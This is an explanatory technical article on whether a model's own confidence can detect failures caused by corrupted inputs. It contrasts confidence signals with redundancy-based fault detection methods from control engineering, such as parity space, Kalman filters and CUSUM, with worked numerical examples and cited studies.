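# Can a model's own confidence be trusted to flag failures caused by its corrupted inputs?

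## What the question is and the terms it needs

Machine-learning models work from photographs, sensor readings and documents, any of which can misrepresent the world. Many models also give a confidence, a number for how likely their answer is to be right. An obvious way to use it is to act on the answer when confidence is high and call a person when it is low, but this may not be reliable when the input itself is bad. Suppose a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question and replies in text, gets a photograph of a meal taken in a nearly dark room. It picks the wrong dish from a list of four and reports 90% confidence. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) darkened food photographs until one small model got only 22% of them right, while its stated confidence still averaged 87%.

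### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the cause of an error. In the case of the dark photograph, the lack of light is the fault, the distorted features the network computes from it are the error, and the wrong dish is the failure.

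A fault often doesn't lead to a failure. Many errors never reach the output, because a later step overwrites them or no later step uses the affected part of the state. A fault from outside also does harm only if the system has a weakness to it. For example, a model trained on plenty of dark photographs might have named the dish correctly anyway.

Avižienis and colleagues also separate failures that come with a warning from failures that do not. The warning mechanism can itself fail, either by raising a false alarm or by missing a real failure. A confidence score used as an alarm is one such mechanism, and it misses a real failure when it is 90% for the wrong dish.

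Other fields use the same words differently. Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, fog is not strictly a fault, because nothing in the camera has malfunctioned. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, follow the common practice in perception research and call anything that corrupts the sensor's output a fault. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) adopts a software standard in which the error comes first and the fault is its manifestation. For corrupted inputs, the broad sense, with the fault first, is the useful one, because a model that gets a blurred picture has the same problem whether the cause was rain or a damaged lens. Statisticians call any wrong answer an error, as in "error rate" and "error detection".

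### Kinds of corruption

A corrupted input misrepresents what it is meant to report. For example, a thermometer's reading in a 20 °C room can be corrupted in most of the ways that matter.

| Kind | What the thermometer reports | A counterpart elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 17, 24, 19, 22: random scatter around the true value | Grain in a photograph taken in low light |
| Loss | Nothing, or a series with gaps | A page missing from a document |
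| Bias | 23 every time: a constant offset | A camera mounted slightly off its axis |
| Drift | 20, then 21, then 22 over some weeks | A camera that vibration slowly turns |
| Stuck value | 20 for hours while the room warms to 26 | A frozen video frame |
| Plausible but false content | A correct reading from a different room | A forged invoice |

The meaning of "drift" also varies slightly between papers. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) treats drift as a gradual change and notes that a constant offset can result from earlier drift. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) models drift as a constant offset over the whole stretch of data that the forecasting model receives. The two definitions are nearly equivalent when the stretch is short and the drift is slow.

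Not all of these corruptions are visible in the data. A gap is obvious, but a stuck value can be harder to detect. *Tureis* (2026), a study of faults in smart-home sensors, defines a stuck value as a fixed reading that lasts longer than expected, and notes that the reading may lie within the normal range. A range check would then miss it, and only the lack of variation would reveal the fault. Plausible false content may leave no trace. For example, radar can register a "ghost" vehicle when its signal returns via a reflective surface, and every line of a forged invoice can look correct.

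### Confidence signals

A confidence signal is any number taken from the model itself as a sign that its answer is right. Four are in common use.

**Maximum class probability** is the largest probability a classifier assigns to any class, used as its confidence. A network that sorts pictures into ten classes computes a raw score *z* for each class. A function called softmax then gives class *j* the probability exp(*z*ⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ₖ) over all ten classes. The ten probabilities add up to 1 whatever the picture shows, even if it is a black frame.

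**Ensemble spread** needs several networks, usually of the same design but trained from different random starting points. The average of their probabilities gives one score, and how much they disagree gives another. A similar method for language models needs only one network. It samples several answers to the same question and measures how well they agree.

**Token probability** is the probability that a text-generating model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer, but it shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers usually use an average instead. For a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36, the geometric mean is 0.60, and the ordinary mean, which Ferdous used, is 0.65.

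**Stated confidence** is what the model writes when asked how sure it is. It is generated text like any other, and it depends heavily on the wording of the request. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five Qwen2.5 models for a number from 0 to 100 and, separately, for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". The rank correlation between the two was only 0.13.

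A result about one of these signals therefore does not carry over to another. Studies that compare token probability with stated confidence disagree about which is better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the conclusion can depend on the measurement method, even for the same answers.

### Selective prediction and how to score it

In selective prediction, a model *h* answers an input *x* only if the score from a function *g* is at least a threshold τ, and otherwise the system abstains. This notation follows Rabanser and Papernot (2025), *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* Coverage is the share of inputs that get an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if wrong answers tend to have low scores. If the score ranked every right answer above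 every wrong one, a model that is right 90% of the time could answer 90% of its inputs and make no mistakes.

Calibration error and error-detection AUROC are two common measures of a confidence signal. A signal is calibrated if answers given with confidence *p* are right a fraction *p* of the time. To compute calibration error, one groups the answers into bins by confidence, then averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Error-detection AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

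The two can disagree completely. Take a model that gives 100 answers, each at 90% confidence, of which 90 are right.

- All the answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.90. The calibration error is 0.
- There are 90 × 10 = 900 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and every pair is a tie. The AUROC is 450/900, or 0.5.
- A threshold at or below 90% accepts all 100 answers, with a selective risk of 10%. A threshold above 90% accepts none. No threshold separates right from wrong.

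If corruption cuts accuracy to 22% while confidence stays at 90%, the calibration error becomes 0.90 − 0.22 = 0.68, close to the 0.65 that Ferdous measured on the darkest photographs. AUROC is still 0.5. Selective risk rises from 10% to 78%, but coverage stays at 100%, so an operator who watches how often the system abstains sees no change. The calibration error reflects the damage, but computing it requires the correct answers.

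Real signals can come close to the constant one in the example. When Ghosh and colleagues asked models for a numeric confidence, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. On 842 questions that allowed a direct comparison, confidence from the five labels, after recalibration, had about half the calibration error of agreement among sampled answers (0.037 against 0.070). It also had only half the resolution, which measures how well a signal separates likely successes from likely failures. The recalibrated scores were mostly close to the models' overall accuracy, which keeps calibration error low even if the scores do little to identify failures.

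Researchers disagree about whether calibration or AUROC is the better measure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it ignores whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy. Ferdous prefers AUROC because a nearly constant signal can look well calibrated while carrying no information. Calibration matters more to someone who reads "90%" and decides what to do, while ranking, which AUROC measures, matters more to a system that must choose which answers to withhold. Recalibration helps such a system little, as Rabanser and Papernot show, because a rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the same answers accepted at any given coverage. Calibration figures for commercial models may also be unavailable. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the documentation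 of nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

AUROC also depends on which inputs it is computed over. Suppose the model in the example had lowered its confidence from 90% to 30% on all 100 dark photographs. All scores within the dark set would still be tied, so its AUROC would be 0.5, as it is for the clean set. Pooling all 200 answers would raise the AUROC to about 0.84, but only because the score separates dark pictures from clean ones. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show which of the dark pictures the model got right.

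### Is the input corrupted, or is the answer wrong?

Whether an input is corrupted and whether the model's answer is wrong are separate questions, because a model can answer correctly from a corrupted input and wrongly from a clean one. A monitor that is good at detecting one can be poor at detecting the other. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened small photographs and gave them to a ten-class classifier. The classifier got 93.7% of the originals right, 80.4% at twice the brightness, 55.2% at three times and 37.9% at four. Given 100 originals and 100 pictures at twice the brightness, a detector that flagged every brightened picture and no originals would reject about 80 right answers. It would also miss the 6 or so wrong answers on the originals, and so catch only about three quarters of all the mistakes.

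In a similar exercise, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data, and counted the wrong answers it would miss across 27 sets of such inputs. Even when the unfamiliar pictures showed classes the network had never learned, so that every answer to them was wrong, the detector typically missed more than 7% of all mistakes. It missed more when the pictures were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated. The exact shares depend on how many clean pictures are included, but the detector will miss some mistakes as long as the model makes any on clean inputs. They conclude that a monitor should be judged by the wrong answers it catches.

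The other question is also worth keeping, because a correct answer may not be a justified one. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) points out that a degraded picture may hold too little information to justify any answer, and the model may still give the right one by luck. Random guessing among four dishes is right 25% of the time, so a system that counts the 22% from the dark photographs as successes is probably counting mostly lucky guesses.

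A model's confidence is at best indirect evidence of whether its input is corrupted. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that detectors built on uncertainty measure how unsure a model is, which is different from whether the input is unfamiliar. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a network trained on handwritten digits was quite sure about some pictures of clothing and unsure about some ordinary digits. Corrupted inputs can also be familiar, since readings from a sensor stuck at an everyday value, or a competent forgery, can look just like the training data.

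### What makes a monitor independent

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors by the data they use. Their example is a system that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. One monitor uses position and attitude sensors to check that the aircraft is where the system was designed to work. An input check measures properties of the picture, such as brightness, without using anything the model computes. An internal-feature monitor uses the model's activations or raw output scores. Dario and colleagues note that when anything the model produces, including its confidence, looks odd, nobody can tell whether the input was strange or the model misread a normal one.

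An independent signal is evidence about the input or the outcome that is separate from the model and that the corruption in question does not also affect. Five networks in an ensemble are separate computations, but all five get the same dark photograph. Two cameras in the same fog are separate devices with a common-mode fault, a single cause that corrupts several channels in the same way. A signal can also be unaffected by the corruption and still not help. When Dario and colleagues added blur and fog to the runway pictures, the position and attitude readings stayed correct, so a monitor that checked only those readings could not detect the corruption. A useful signal is a second source of evidence about the same fact, such as a light meter beside the camera or the supplier's own record of the invoice.

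Fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) is the branch of control engineering for detecting faults, locating the faulty part and restoring safe operation, for instance by switching to a spare unit. Its characteristic test compares a measurement with the value implied by other measurements, and needs no confidence score from the component under test.

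## How redundancy reveals a faulty input

To check a reading, a system needs a second way to measure or calculate the same quantity. Suppose an aircraft's only source of height data is an altimeter that shows 1,300 m when the true height is 1,000 m. Nothing on board can reveal the error. Engineers can add a second source by installing another altimeter or by calculating the height from other measurements.

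### Duplicate sensors and calculated values

If two altimeters disagree, at least one is wrong. With three, the system can also vote, by taking the middle reading or by dropping an altimeter that disagrees with the other two.

Analytical redundancy uses a known relation in place of the extra sensor. *Data-driven Residual Generation for Early Fault Detection with Limited Data* (Khorasgani, Farahat and Gupta, 2021) gives the example of a resistor. A system can compute the residual *r* = *R*ₙ − *V*/*I* from the measured voltage *V*, the measured current *I* and the nominal resistance *R*ₙ. At 10 volts and 2 amperes, a 5-ohm resistor gives a residual of zero. If the ammeter then sticks at 2.5 amperes, the residual becomes 1 ohm. A real change in the resistor could have the same effect, so this residual can reveal a fault but can't identify its source.

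Both approaches have drawbacks. Duplicate sensors add weight and use power, and identical ones often share a weakness. If ice blocks two of three sensors in the same way, they outvote the healthy one. Voting has failed like this in real accidents. Analytical redundancy can compare sensors that work on different physical principles, which makes a common-mode fault less likely, but it needs reliable software and an accurate relation between the sensors' readings. Hu and Seiler (2013), who study how to certify such systems for aircraft, note that engineers can calculate the reliability of duplicated hardware from known component failure rates. With analytical redundancy, reliability also depends on the detection algorithm. Hu and Seiler (2015) showed how to calculate the hourly failure rate of one such system, a pair of actuators with an algorithm that switches between them.

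### The four steps of FDIR

Chow and Willsky, in *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems* (1984), divide fault detection into generating residuals and making a decision from them. A complete FDIR system has four steps:

1. Residual generation: compute quantities that stay near zero when nothing is faulty.
2. Threshold test: raise an alarm when a residual is too large for noise to explain.
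3. Isolation: work out from the pattern of alarms which part is faulty.
4. Recovery: stop relying on that part and restore safe operation.

The first step is difficult because measurements change constantly even when nothing is faulty. Varga (2019), in *Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, requires that a residual be unaffected by control inputs and outside disturbances, such as wind, but respond to every fault of interest.

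### Cancelling the unknown state

Nobody knows the aircraft's true height, so a useful residual can't depend on it. The parity-space method removes it with some algebra. Write the readings of all the sensors as one vector *y*:

*y* = *Hx* + *f* + *n*

Here *x* is the unknown state (in this case just the height), *H* is a matrix that gives the reading of each healthy sensor for any state, *f* is the fault and *n* is the noise. Now choose a matrix *W* such that *WH* = 0, and multiply the readings by it:

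*r* = *Wy* = *WHx* + *Wf* + *Wn* = *Wf* + *Wn*

The state has dropped out, so the residual depends only on the fault and the noise and is the same at 300 m as at 10,000 m. The number of independent residuals is the number of sensors minus the number of unknowns they determine, so a system with only as many sensors as unknowns has none. The method extends beyond machines. *New perspectives for the fitness fatigue model* (2026), a paper on how athletes respond to training, describes the same elimination.

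For three altimeters, *H* is a column of three ones, because each healthy altimeter reads the height itself. The rows (1, −1, 0), (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1) all give zero when multiplied by *H*, and each takes the difference between two readings. If the altimeters show 1,000, 1,002 and 1,300 m, the differences are:

- first minus second: −2 m
- first minus third: −300 m
- second minus third: −298 m

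Only two of the three are independent, since the third is the second minus the first, but using all three makes the pattern easier to read.

### Reading the fault signature

A fault in one of three altimeters affects the two pairwise differences that include it, but not the third. A fault signature matrix records this pattern, with a 1 for each difference, or residual, that the fault affects and a 0 for any that it doesn't.

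| Difference | Fault in first | Fault in second | Fault in third | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First − second | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 (−2 m) |
| First − third | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (−300 m) |
| Second − third | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 (−298 m) |

The observed pattern, 0-1-1, matches the column for the third altimeter, so the system drops that one and continues with about 1,001 m.

Varga gives general conditions for what such patterns can distinguish. The unknown height counts as one disturbance, and detection normally needs more measurements than disturbances, so two altimeters are enough. Isolating a fault with one zero in each row of the matrix normally takes more than 1 + 1 measurements, which means three altimeters. Isolating any combination of simultaneous faults would take at least as many measurements as disturbances and possible faults combined. Altimeters alone can never meet that condition because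 each one adds a possible fault along with its measurement, so ten altimeters would need eleven measurements.

*Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) extends this reasoning to more complex systems. Each fault can push the measurements only in certain directions, so identifying which fault occurred depends on how much the directions of different faults overlap.

### Faults that no residual reveals

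The table assumes only one altimeter is faulty. Suppose instead that the true height is 700 m and the first two altimeters share an error of +300 m. The readings are then 1,000, 1,002 and 700 m, and the differences are −2, 300 and 302 m. The pattern is again 0-1-1, which marks the third altimeter as faulty although it is the only healthy one.

The fault is *f* = (300, 300, 0), which equals (300, 300, 300) + (0, 0, −300). The first part looks the same as a 300 m gain in height, so *W* removes it. What remains is identical to an error of −300 m in the third altimeter, so the three readings fit both explanations. The system chooses the single fault on the assumption that one failure is more likely than two matching ones, which holds only if the altimeters fail independently.

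If all three altimeters share the +300 m error, *Wf* is zero and there is no alarm. A fault does not change the residuals whenever it lies in the range of *H*, meaning that *f* = *Hc* for some *c*. The readings are then *y* = *H*(*x* + *c*) + *n*, which is what healthy sensors would report if the state were *x* + *c*, so choosing a different *W* or lowering the threshold will not help. Similarly, a forged invoice passes every arithmetic check if its line items, tax and total agree.

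*Information-Driven Fault Detection and Identification for Multi-Agent Spacecraft Systems* (2025) describes a related limit in an earlier method for groups of cooperating agents. Because of how that method sets its threshold, it can detect only faults that lie outside the set of feasible states.

An attacker can exploit this. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed (2026), in *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins*, simulated four oil wells with 15 instruments and checked them with twelve physical relations, such as the balance between the flow from the wells and the flow in the shared pipe. In one test, an attacker altered seven sensors together so that the readings would still nearly satisfy every relation. The system raised an alarm in 45% of these episodes, against about 8% expected by chance, but attributed only 2% to an attack. Aljumaily and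 colleagues think it caught this many because their attacker ignored the delay with which the wells heat up and cool down. An attacker who accounted for that delay might have been caught less often.

The remedy is to add a measurement that the fault does not affect. If a satellite navigation receiver reports 1,000 m while three altimeters agree on 1,300 m, the altimeters' shared error is no longer in the range of *H*, and the receiver differs from each altimeter by 300 m. These differences reveal a fault, but a simple majority vote would wrongly reject the receiver. To isolate the fault, the system must also account for the fact that the altimeters can fail together, and count their agreement as one piece of evidence.

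### Observers and Kalman filters

The altimeter example uses readings from a single moment. Many systems have too few sensors for that, but engineers know how their state changes over time. An observer is a model that runs alongside the real system. At each step *k* it predicts the measurement, takes the difference from the actual one, and uses part of that difference to correct its estimate of the state:

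*r*(*k*) = *y*(*k*) − *Cx̂*(*k*)

*x̂*(*k*+1) = *Ax̂*(*k*) + *Bu*(*k*) + *Lr*(*k*)

Here *x̂* is the estimated state and *u* is the known control input. *A* and *B* describe how the state changes, and *C*, like *H* earlier, gives the readings of healthy sensors. The gain *L* sets how strongly the estimate follows the measurements. The control input affects the model and the real system alike, so it cancels out of the residual *r*. With a suitable gain, the effect of a wrong starting estimate decays over time.

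The parity-space method is closely related to observers and also works over time. The version in *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals* (2026) stacks several successive measurements, subtracts the effect of the known inputs, and multiplies the result by a matrix that cancels the unknown starting state.

A Kalman filter is an observer that calculates its gain from the expected noise. Engineers call its residual the innovation, and the filter also calculates how large the innovation should normally be. The uncertainty it reports is a confidence signal, and a standard linear Kalman filter calculates it without using the readings. If the altimeter is 300 m off, the innovation changes, but the filter reports the same margin of error for its height as it would with a healthy altimeter.

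The innovation, or residual, can also return to normal while the fault remains. Take an observer with one altimeter, an accurate vertical-speed sensor, a gain of 0.1 and ten updates a second. If the altimeter suddenly reads 300 m too high, the residual starts at 300 m and shrinks by a tenth with each update, to 36 m after two seconds and about 4 m after four. By then the observer's height estimate is nearly 300 m too high. *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) distinguishes such faults, which show only in a short transient, from those that keep the residual away from zero for as long as they last. Slow drift is even harder to detect. If the altimeter drifts by 1 m a minute, the residual settles at less than 2 cm, which would be lost in the noise, while the error in height keeps growing.

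One defence is to reject a suspicious measurement before it can alter the estimate. *Flight-Ready Precise and Robust Carrier-Phase GNSS Navigation Software for Distributed Space Systems* (Low, Bell and D'Amico, 2025) describes software that does this for spacecraft flying in formation, whose relative position must be known to within a centimetre. The software first discards implausible or outdated data, then any measurement whose squared innovation is more than, for example, five times the filter's predicted variance.

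Low and colleagues' software also checks whether this filter is still working properly. It keeps a running mean and variance of the innovations and counts the outliers. For any distribution with a single peak, at most about 4.9% of values can lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, so a larger share indicates a fault. In a simulation, they made six of one spacecraft's twelve channels jump by about 1,500 wavelengths, to imitate a receiver miscounting radio waves. The software rejected most of the bad measurements, and those it accepted pushed the outlier count over the limit. It then reset the affected estimates, and the innovations returned to normal after one orbit. However, the rejection test depends on the filter's own uncertainty, so a filter that starts out overconfident may reject good measurements, and one that starts out underconfident may accept bad ones.

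### Setting the threshold

Suppose the noise in each altimeter is independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5 m. Variances add, so the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²) = 7.07 m. Noise alone exceeds a threshold of three standard deviations, or 21.2 m, in 0.27% of checks. At ten checks a second, or 36,000 an hour, that is about 97 false alarms an hour for each pair of altimeters. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations, or 35.4 m, reduces this to about one every two days.

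Either threshold catches a 300 m error at once, but the choice matters for small faults. *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026) notes that higher thresholds can delay detection of these faults or miss them. If one altimeter reads 10 m too high, the lower threshold raises an alarm after about two seconds on average. The higher one takes about ten minutes, because an alarm then requires an unusually large burst of noise in the same direction as the error.

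### Adding up weak evidence

A threshold test throws away each residual after checking it. A 10 m offset is hard to see in one difference but easy to see in the average of a hundred, whose standard deviation is only 0.7 m. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, uses this. It keeps a running total *S*, and from each new residual it subtracts a small allowance *a*:

*S*(*k*) = max(0, *S*(*k*−1) + *r*(*k*) − *a*)

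Noise averages to zero, so subtracting the allowance at each check keeps pulling the total back towards zero. A lasting offset larger than the allowance makes the total climb until it passes a limit. With an allowance of 5 m, a 10 m offset adds 5 m to the total per check on average, so the total reaches a limit of 70 m after about 14 checks. A second total detects negative offsets in the same way. A standard approximation gives the false-alarm rate.

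| Test on one difference | False alarms per hour | Average time to detect a 10 m offset |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of three standard deviations | 97 | 2 seconds |
| Threshold of five standard deviations | 0.02 | 10 minutes |
| CUSUM, 5 m allowance, 70 m limit | 0.01 | 1.5 seconds |

For a drift of 1 m a minute, this CUSUM typically raises an alarm when the error is about 4 m, compared with about 12 m for the five-deviation threshold. The CUSUM can raise an alarm even before the error exceeds the allowance, because noise can push the total over the limit. These figures assume that the noise in one check is independent of the noise in the next. Real noise is often correlated between checks, which causes the CUSUM to raise more false alarms than the calculation predicts.

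CUSUM works best when the designer knows roughly how large a fault to expect. The generalised likelihood ratio test does not need that estimate. For each time in a recent window when the fault could have started, it adds up the residuals since then, squares the sum and divides by the number of residuals. The largest result is the test statistic. With residuals scaled to a standard deviation of 1, noise alone gives an average of 1 for any one starting time, while a 10 m altimeter offset that has lasted 50 checks gives about 100.

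Martín Gómez, Greś and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Detection under Uncertainty*, tried this test on a simulated offshore wind farm with seven turbines. They injected nine faults, one at a time, at a mean wind speed of 13 m/s. The test found six, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.08%. It missed the other three, in which a sensor read 5% or 10% too high. In earlier work, a CUSUM detector designed for blade angles had caught one of those three about 12 seconds after the fault began.

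One of the six successes is doubtful. Martín Gómez and colleagues list a blade-angle sensor that drifts by 0.00004 degrees a second and report detecting the fault after 0.1 seconds, when the error would have been only 0.000004 degrees. Either the drift rate is a misprint or something else set off the alarm. Their window covers only about 0.6 seconds, so the test has little chance to accumulate evidence of a very slow drift.

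### Residuals learned from healthy data

Writing down the physics of a complex machine takes a lot of work. Instead, engineers can train a model on data from normal operation to predict one measurement from others, and use its prediction error as the residual. Khorasgani and colleagues look for the smallest set of measurements that predicts each target well enough. Fewer faults can then affect any one residual, which makes it easier to isolate the fault. Because the method needs no examples of faults, it can in principle detect kinds that nobody has recorded.

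Jung (2019), in *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals*, tested the idea on a simulation of two connected water tanks. He trained seven networks on fault-free data, each using a different part of the system's known structure. When he simulated a leak in the first tank, the residuals from two networks clearly changed. The only parts both networks covered were the water level in that tank and the sensor on its outflow, which left two possible locations for the fault, including the correct one. A third residual should also have changed, which would have singled out the tank, but its network was probably not accurate enough.

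A learned residual adds a problem because the network's prediction may be wrong for reasons unrelated to any fault. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with an ensemble of networks. Each network predicts both a measurement and its likely variation, and the alarm threshold rises when the predicted variation is large. If the networks disagree too much, the system reports that conditions are out of range and raises no fault alarm. It thus uses their disagreement as a confidence signal to decide when to trust a residual.

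Mohammadi and colleagues compared this with a fixed threshold on three systems. In the table, a false alarm means that a residual the fault should not affect raised an alarm, and a miss means that a residual the fault should affect did not.

| System | False alarms, fixed threshold | False alarms, full method | Misses, fixed threshold | Misses, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two water tanks (simulated) | 14.1% | 2.2% | 21.1% | 43.8% |
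| Truck exhaust treatment | 13.8% | 4.0% | 51.1% | 72.9% |
| Petrol engine | 4.8% | 0.4% | 54.3% | 67.3% |

False alarms fell sharply, but misses rose in all three systems. In the water tanks, nearly all of the increase came from the out-of-range rule. With the variable threshold alone, misses were 23.0%. A fault can push the data outside the training range, and the rule then suppresses the alarm that the fault should have caused. The effect on the final diagnosis was smaller because one residual can make up for another. The system as a whole missed 16.8% of faults in the tanks, up from 14.2%. Mohammadi and colleagues also found that their overall measure of diagnostic error improved in all three cases. However, they warn that an abnormal value may not produce any disagreement in the ensemble if a network learned to ignore that measurement during training.

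### When the model of normal behaviour is wrong

A residual is only as reliable as the model behind it. Khorasgani and colleagues give the example of a resistor whose resistance changes with temperature. A system that keeps using the nominal value will raise false alarms on a hot day. Learned models have the same weakness. One network in Mohammadi and colleagues' study had learned a statistical correlation that did not reflect how the tanks really worked, and it kept raising false alarms.

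The effect can be large. When Aljumaily and colleagues moved their oilfield system unchanged to a new simulated site with different wells and a warmer climate, it labelled every alarm an attack. Its macro-F1, a classification score that is 1 when every case is right, fell from 0.82 at the original site to 0.15. In the wind-farm study, the test statistic for any one starting time should in theory average about the number of residuals, which was at most eight, when there is no fault. For one of the two observer designs, the actual averages ranged from 166 to 254.

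However, this kind of error is relatively easy to find. A bad model of normal behaviour usually produces large residuals during normal operation, so engineers can measure the problem, and often fix it, with healthy data alone. Aljumaily and colleagues refitted only the physical relations and the normal spread of their residuals, using 60 fault-free episodes from the new site, and the score rose to 0.83. That result is probably optimistic, because all the simulated oilfield sites obeyed the same physical laws in the same form, and real sites would not match the equations so closely. A model's overconfidence on corrupted inputs is harder to find, because engineers need corrupted inputs and the correct answers to them.

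If a better model isn't available, engineers can raise the threshold, but then they miss more faults. Martín Gómez and colleagues set theirs from healthy data and added variance to some channels to allow for effects their model left out. They say these choices limited false alarms but may have hidden weak faults.

### Isolation by replacement

A faulty reading can distort the predictions for healthy sensors, so the sensor with the largest residual is not always the faulty one. Another way to find the faulty sensor is to replace each suspect reading in turn with an estimate and check whether the readings then agree. Replacing the third altimeter's reading of 1,300 m with 1,001 m, the mean of the other two, reduces the largest difference from 300 m to 2 m. Replacing the first altimeter's reading in the same way leaves a difference of 298 m between the second and the third.

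Dahiya and Gupta (2026), in *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles*, tested this approach on measurements from a 12-litre truck engine. They added five types of artificial fault to five sensors and ran the system on groups of 20 measurements at engine speeds absent from the training data. It issued a diagnosis for 77.3% of the faulty groups, and 92.1% of those diagnoses named the right sensor and the right type of fault. The figure was 96.4% for constant offsets but only 63.1% for readings wrong by a fixed percentage. The replacement step may have contributed little to these results, since a simpler rule that chose the largest adjusted prediction error did almost as well, with 78.0% diagnosed and 91.8% of those correct.

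Dahiya and Gupta's system also uses selective prediction, issuing a diagnosis only when its estimated chance of being correct is high enough. This failed when they tested it on stuck readings, offsets that varied with engine load and simultaneous faults in two sensors, none of which were in its training data. The system still reported one of its five known fault types for 90.2% to 98.5% of the groups. The residuals could reveal a fault, but the confidence score usually failed to flag that the diagnosis was wrong.

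### Recovery

After isolating a fault, a system can switch to another source, reconfigure itself to work without the faulty part, or enter a safe mode with limited functions. Switching is the simplest option when a spare exists, but it leaves less redundancy. If an aircraft has dropped one of its three altimeters, comparing the other two can still reveal a disagreement, but not which one is wrong.

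Reconfiguration often means replacing the faulty measurement with a calculated value. In a second experiment, Dahiya and Gupta replaced a fuel-flow reading only when there was an alarm, the engine was running in familiar conditions and fuel flow was clearly the most suspicious of six sensors. With faults assumed in 1% of operating hours, this cut the average error in calculated carbon dioxide emissions by 83.8%. Replacing every fuel reading made the error more than six times as large as it was with no correction, because even good estimates are less accurate than a healthy sensor. Another option is to estimate the size of the fault and subtract it, but *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) shows that this requires stricter conditions than detection alone.

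The right response also depends on the cause. In the oilfield study, a worn sensor needs maintenance, while an attack requires disconnecting part of the network. The system detected attacks after a median of 1.7 hours, but it correctly identified only 42% of them then and 73% six hours later. Under the costs that Aljumaily and colleagues assumed, acting at once on the most likely cause was about twice as expensive as treating every alarm as an attack. Letting the system refer unclear cases to an analyst was cheaper than either.

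A safe mode is useful when the system can detect a fault but not isolate it, or has no time to investigate. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) assigns immediate protection to simple local logic with a guaranteed response time, and does not let machine-learning forecasts of wear override hard safety limits without an independently validated path. The study also advises against relying on a single sensor for any critical function if the sensor's failure would look the same as the failure it is meant to detect.

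## Why a confidence score can miss a corrupted input

A residual compares a measurement with something else. A model calculates its confidence from the input it receives, so if that input is corrupted, there may be nothing to compare it with. Several mathematical results show when this is a problem, but each depends on particular assumptions, and none shows that confidence always fails.

### When the corrupted input looks normal

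Suppose a room's temperature varies between 18 and 22 °C, and a faulty thermometer has frozen at its last reading, 20 °C. A model that receives only the current reading gets the same input from this thermometer as from a working one when the room is at 20 °C. Its confidence is therefore the same in both cases and can't reveal which thermometer is stuck.

Total variation distance, or TV, measures how easy it is to tell two kinds of input apart. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of input *x* when nothing is wrong and *q*(*x*) is its probability under the fault, then

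TV = ½ Σ |*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)|

It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are the same, and 1 when no input could come from both. Nielsen (2014), in *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means*, shows that if clean and corrupted inputs are equally common, the best possible test is wrong at a rate of

(1 − TV)/2

In the thermometer example, each of the five readings has probability 0.2 whether the thermometer is healthy or stuck. TV is therefore 0, and even the best test is wrong half the time.

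Further processing of the reading can't make corruption easier to detect. The data processing inequality says that applying a function to data can never increase the total variation distance (TV) between two distributions, and a confidence score is such a function. *The matrix-vector complexity of Ax=b* (2026) uses this inequality to prove that certain computations are hard. *Testing Unate Distributions* (2026) states it for randomised algorithms too, so it also covers confidence based on several sampled answers.

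A second thermometer makes a fault easier to detect. In this simplified room, two healthy thermometers always agree, but if one is stuck, they agree only one time in five. TV rises to 0.8 and the lowest possible error rate falls to 10%. The best test raises an alarm whenever the readings differ. It gives no false alarms, but it misses the 20% of faulty cases in which the room is at the stuck temperature.

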